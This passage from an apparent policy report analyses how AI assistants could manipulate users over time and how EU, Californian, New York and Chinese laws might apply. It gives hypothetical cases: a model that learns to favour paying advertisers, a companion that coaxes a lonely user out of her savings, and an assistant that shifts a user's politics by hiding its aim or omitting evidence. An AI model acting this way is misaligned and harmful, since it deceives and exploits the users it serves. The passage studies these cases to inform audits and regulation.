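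Labels do little to separate advertising from advice. In the shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, even a label combined with a warning had no clear effect on what people chose. A stronger safeguard is to keep the advertiser's payment from affecting the answer. When OpenAI announced tests of advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would label them and show them separately.

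Over months, that separation also has to cover training. If a company rewards its model for conversations that lead to purchases, the model could learn to favour advertisers even if it has no data on who paid. An auditor could check for this by asking the assistant the same questions before and after a business starts advertising, and comparing how often it recommends that business's products.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

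Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To show that an assistant broke the main rule, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
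3. People took a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

A separate rule covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The ban can cover gradual influence. The Act's introductory text says the harm may accumulate over time and the company need not have intended it. There would be a strong case for applying the ban to a companion that spent six months persuading a lonely user to hand over her savings.

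The bakery owner's case would be weak. The third condition is hard to prove because nobody knows what she would have thought about wages without the assistant. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might be able to use an experiment comparing many users with a control group. But the regulator would still have to show that a one-point change in political opinion counts as significant harm. If the assistant made only true statements, the regulator would also have to argue that the assistant was manipulative or deceptive in hiding its aim or leaving out evidence.

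Akbulut and colleagues point out that the law depends on harmful outcomes, while their tests also count failed attempts. They had an ethical reason not to use the legal standard, since researchers can't significantly harm participants to find out whether a model would. Developers' tests can therefore suggest that a model is capable of breaking the law, but not show that it has.

### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

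California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, with exceptions for those used only for purposes such as customer service. The operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts
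- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours of continued use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. It covers systems that retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a conversation about personal matters. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. They also need a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

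The laws in both states are easier to enforce because nobody has to prove manipulation, only that an operator failed to give a notice or follow a procedure. But an operator could meet every requirement even if its companion changed a user's politics over a year. The bakery owner's assistant might not count as a companion, especially in New York, if it never asks how she feels.

General consumer law may be more effective against hidden selling. Under the US ban on deceptive practices, a regulator would have to show that concealing a commission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. The regulator wouldn't need to trace how customers' opinions changed over months.

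### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on AI services that simulate human personality and emotional interaction have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 dealt with manipulation more directly than either American law. It prohibited using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and it prohibited making addiction or control of users' psychology a design goal. It also required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to let users leave emotional companions easily.

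Under the draft's wording, a regulator would have had to show a prohibited method and an unreasonable decision, but not significant harm. This test could cover months of emotional pressure to buy something. It would less clearly cover slow political persuasion, because "unreasonable" is hard to define for an opinion, and an ordinary work assistant might fall outside the rules. The wording also gives officials wide discretion over which decisions count as unreasonable. The final text may differ from the draft on these points.

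California and New York require notices that tell people only that they are talking to a machine. In experiments, telling people this did almost nothing to reduce persuasion, but warning them about one-sided evidence did reduce it. A law better suited to long-term persuasion would require companies to disclose any position or product they have instructed or trained an assistant to promote, and to repeat the disclosure whenever the subject comes up. To prove a violation, a regulator would need the assistant's instructions and training records but would not have to show that any user had changed their mind. Such a law would not cover a slant that nobody intended, so regulators would also need regular outside audits to find it.
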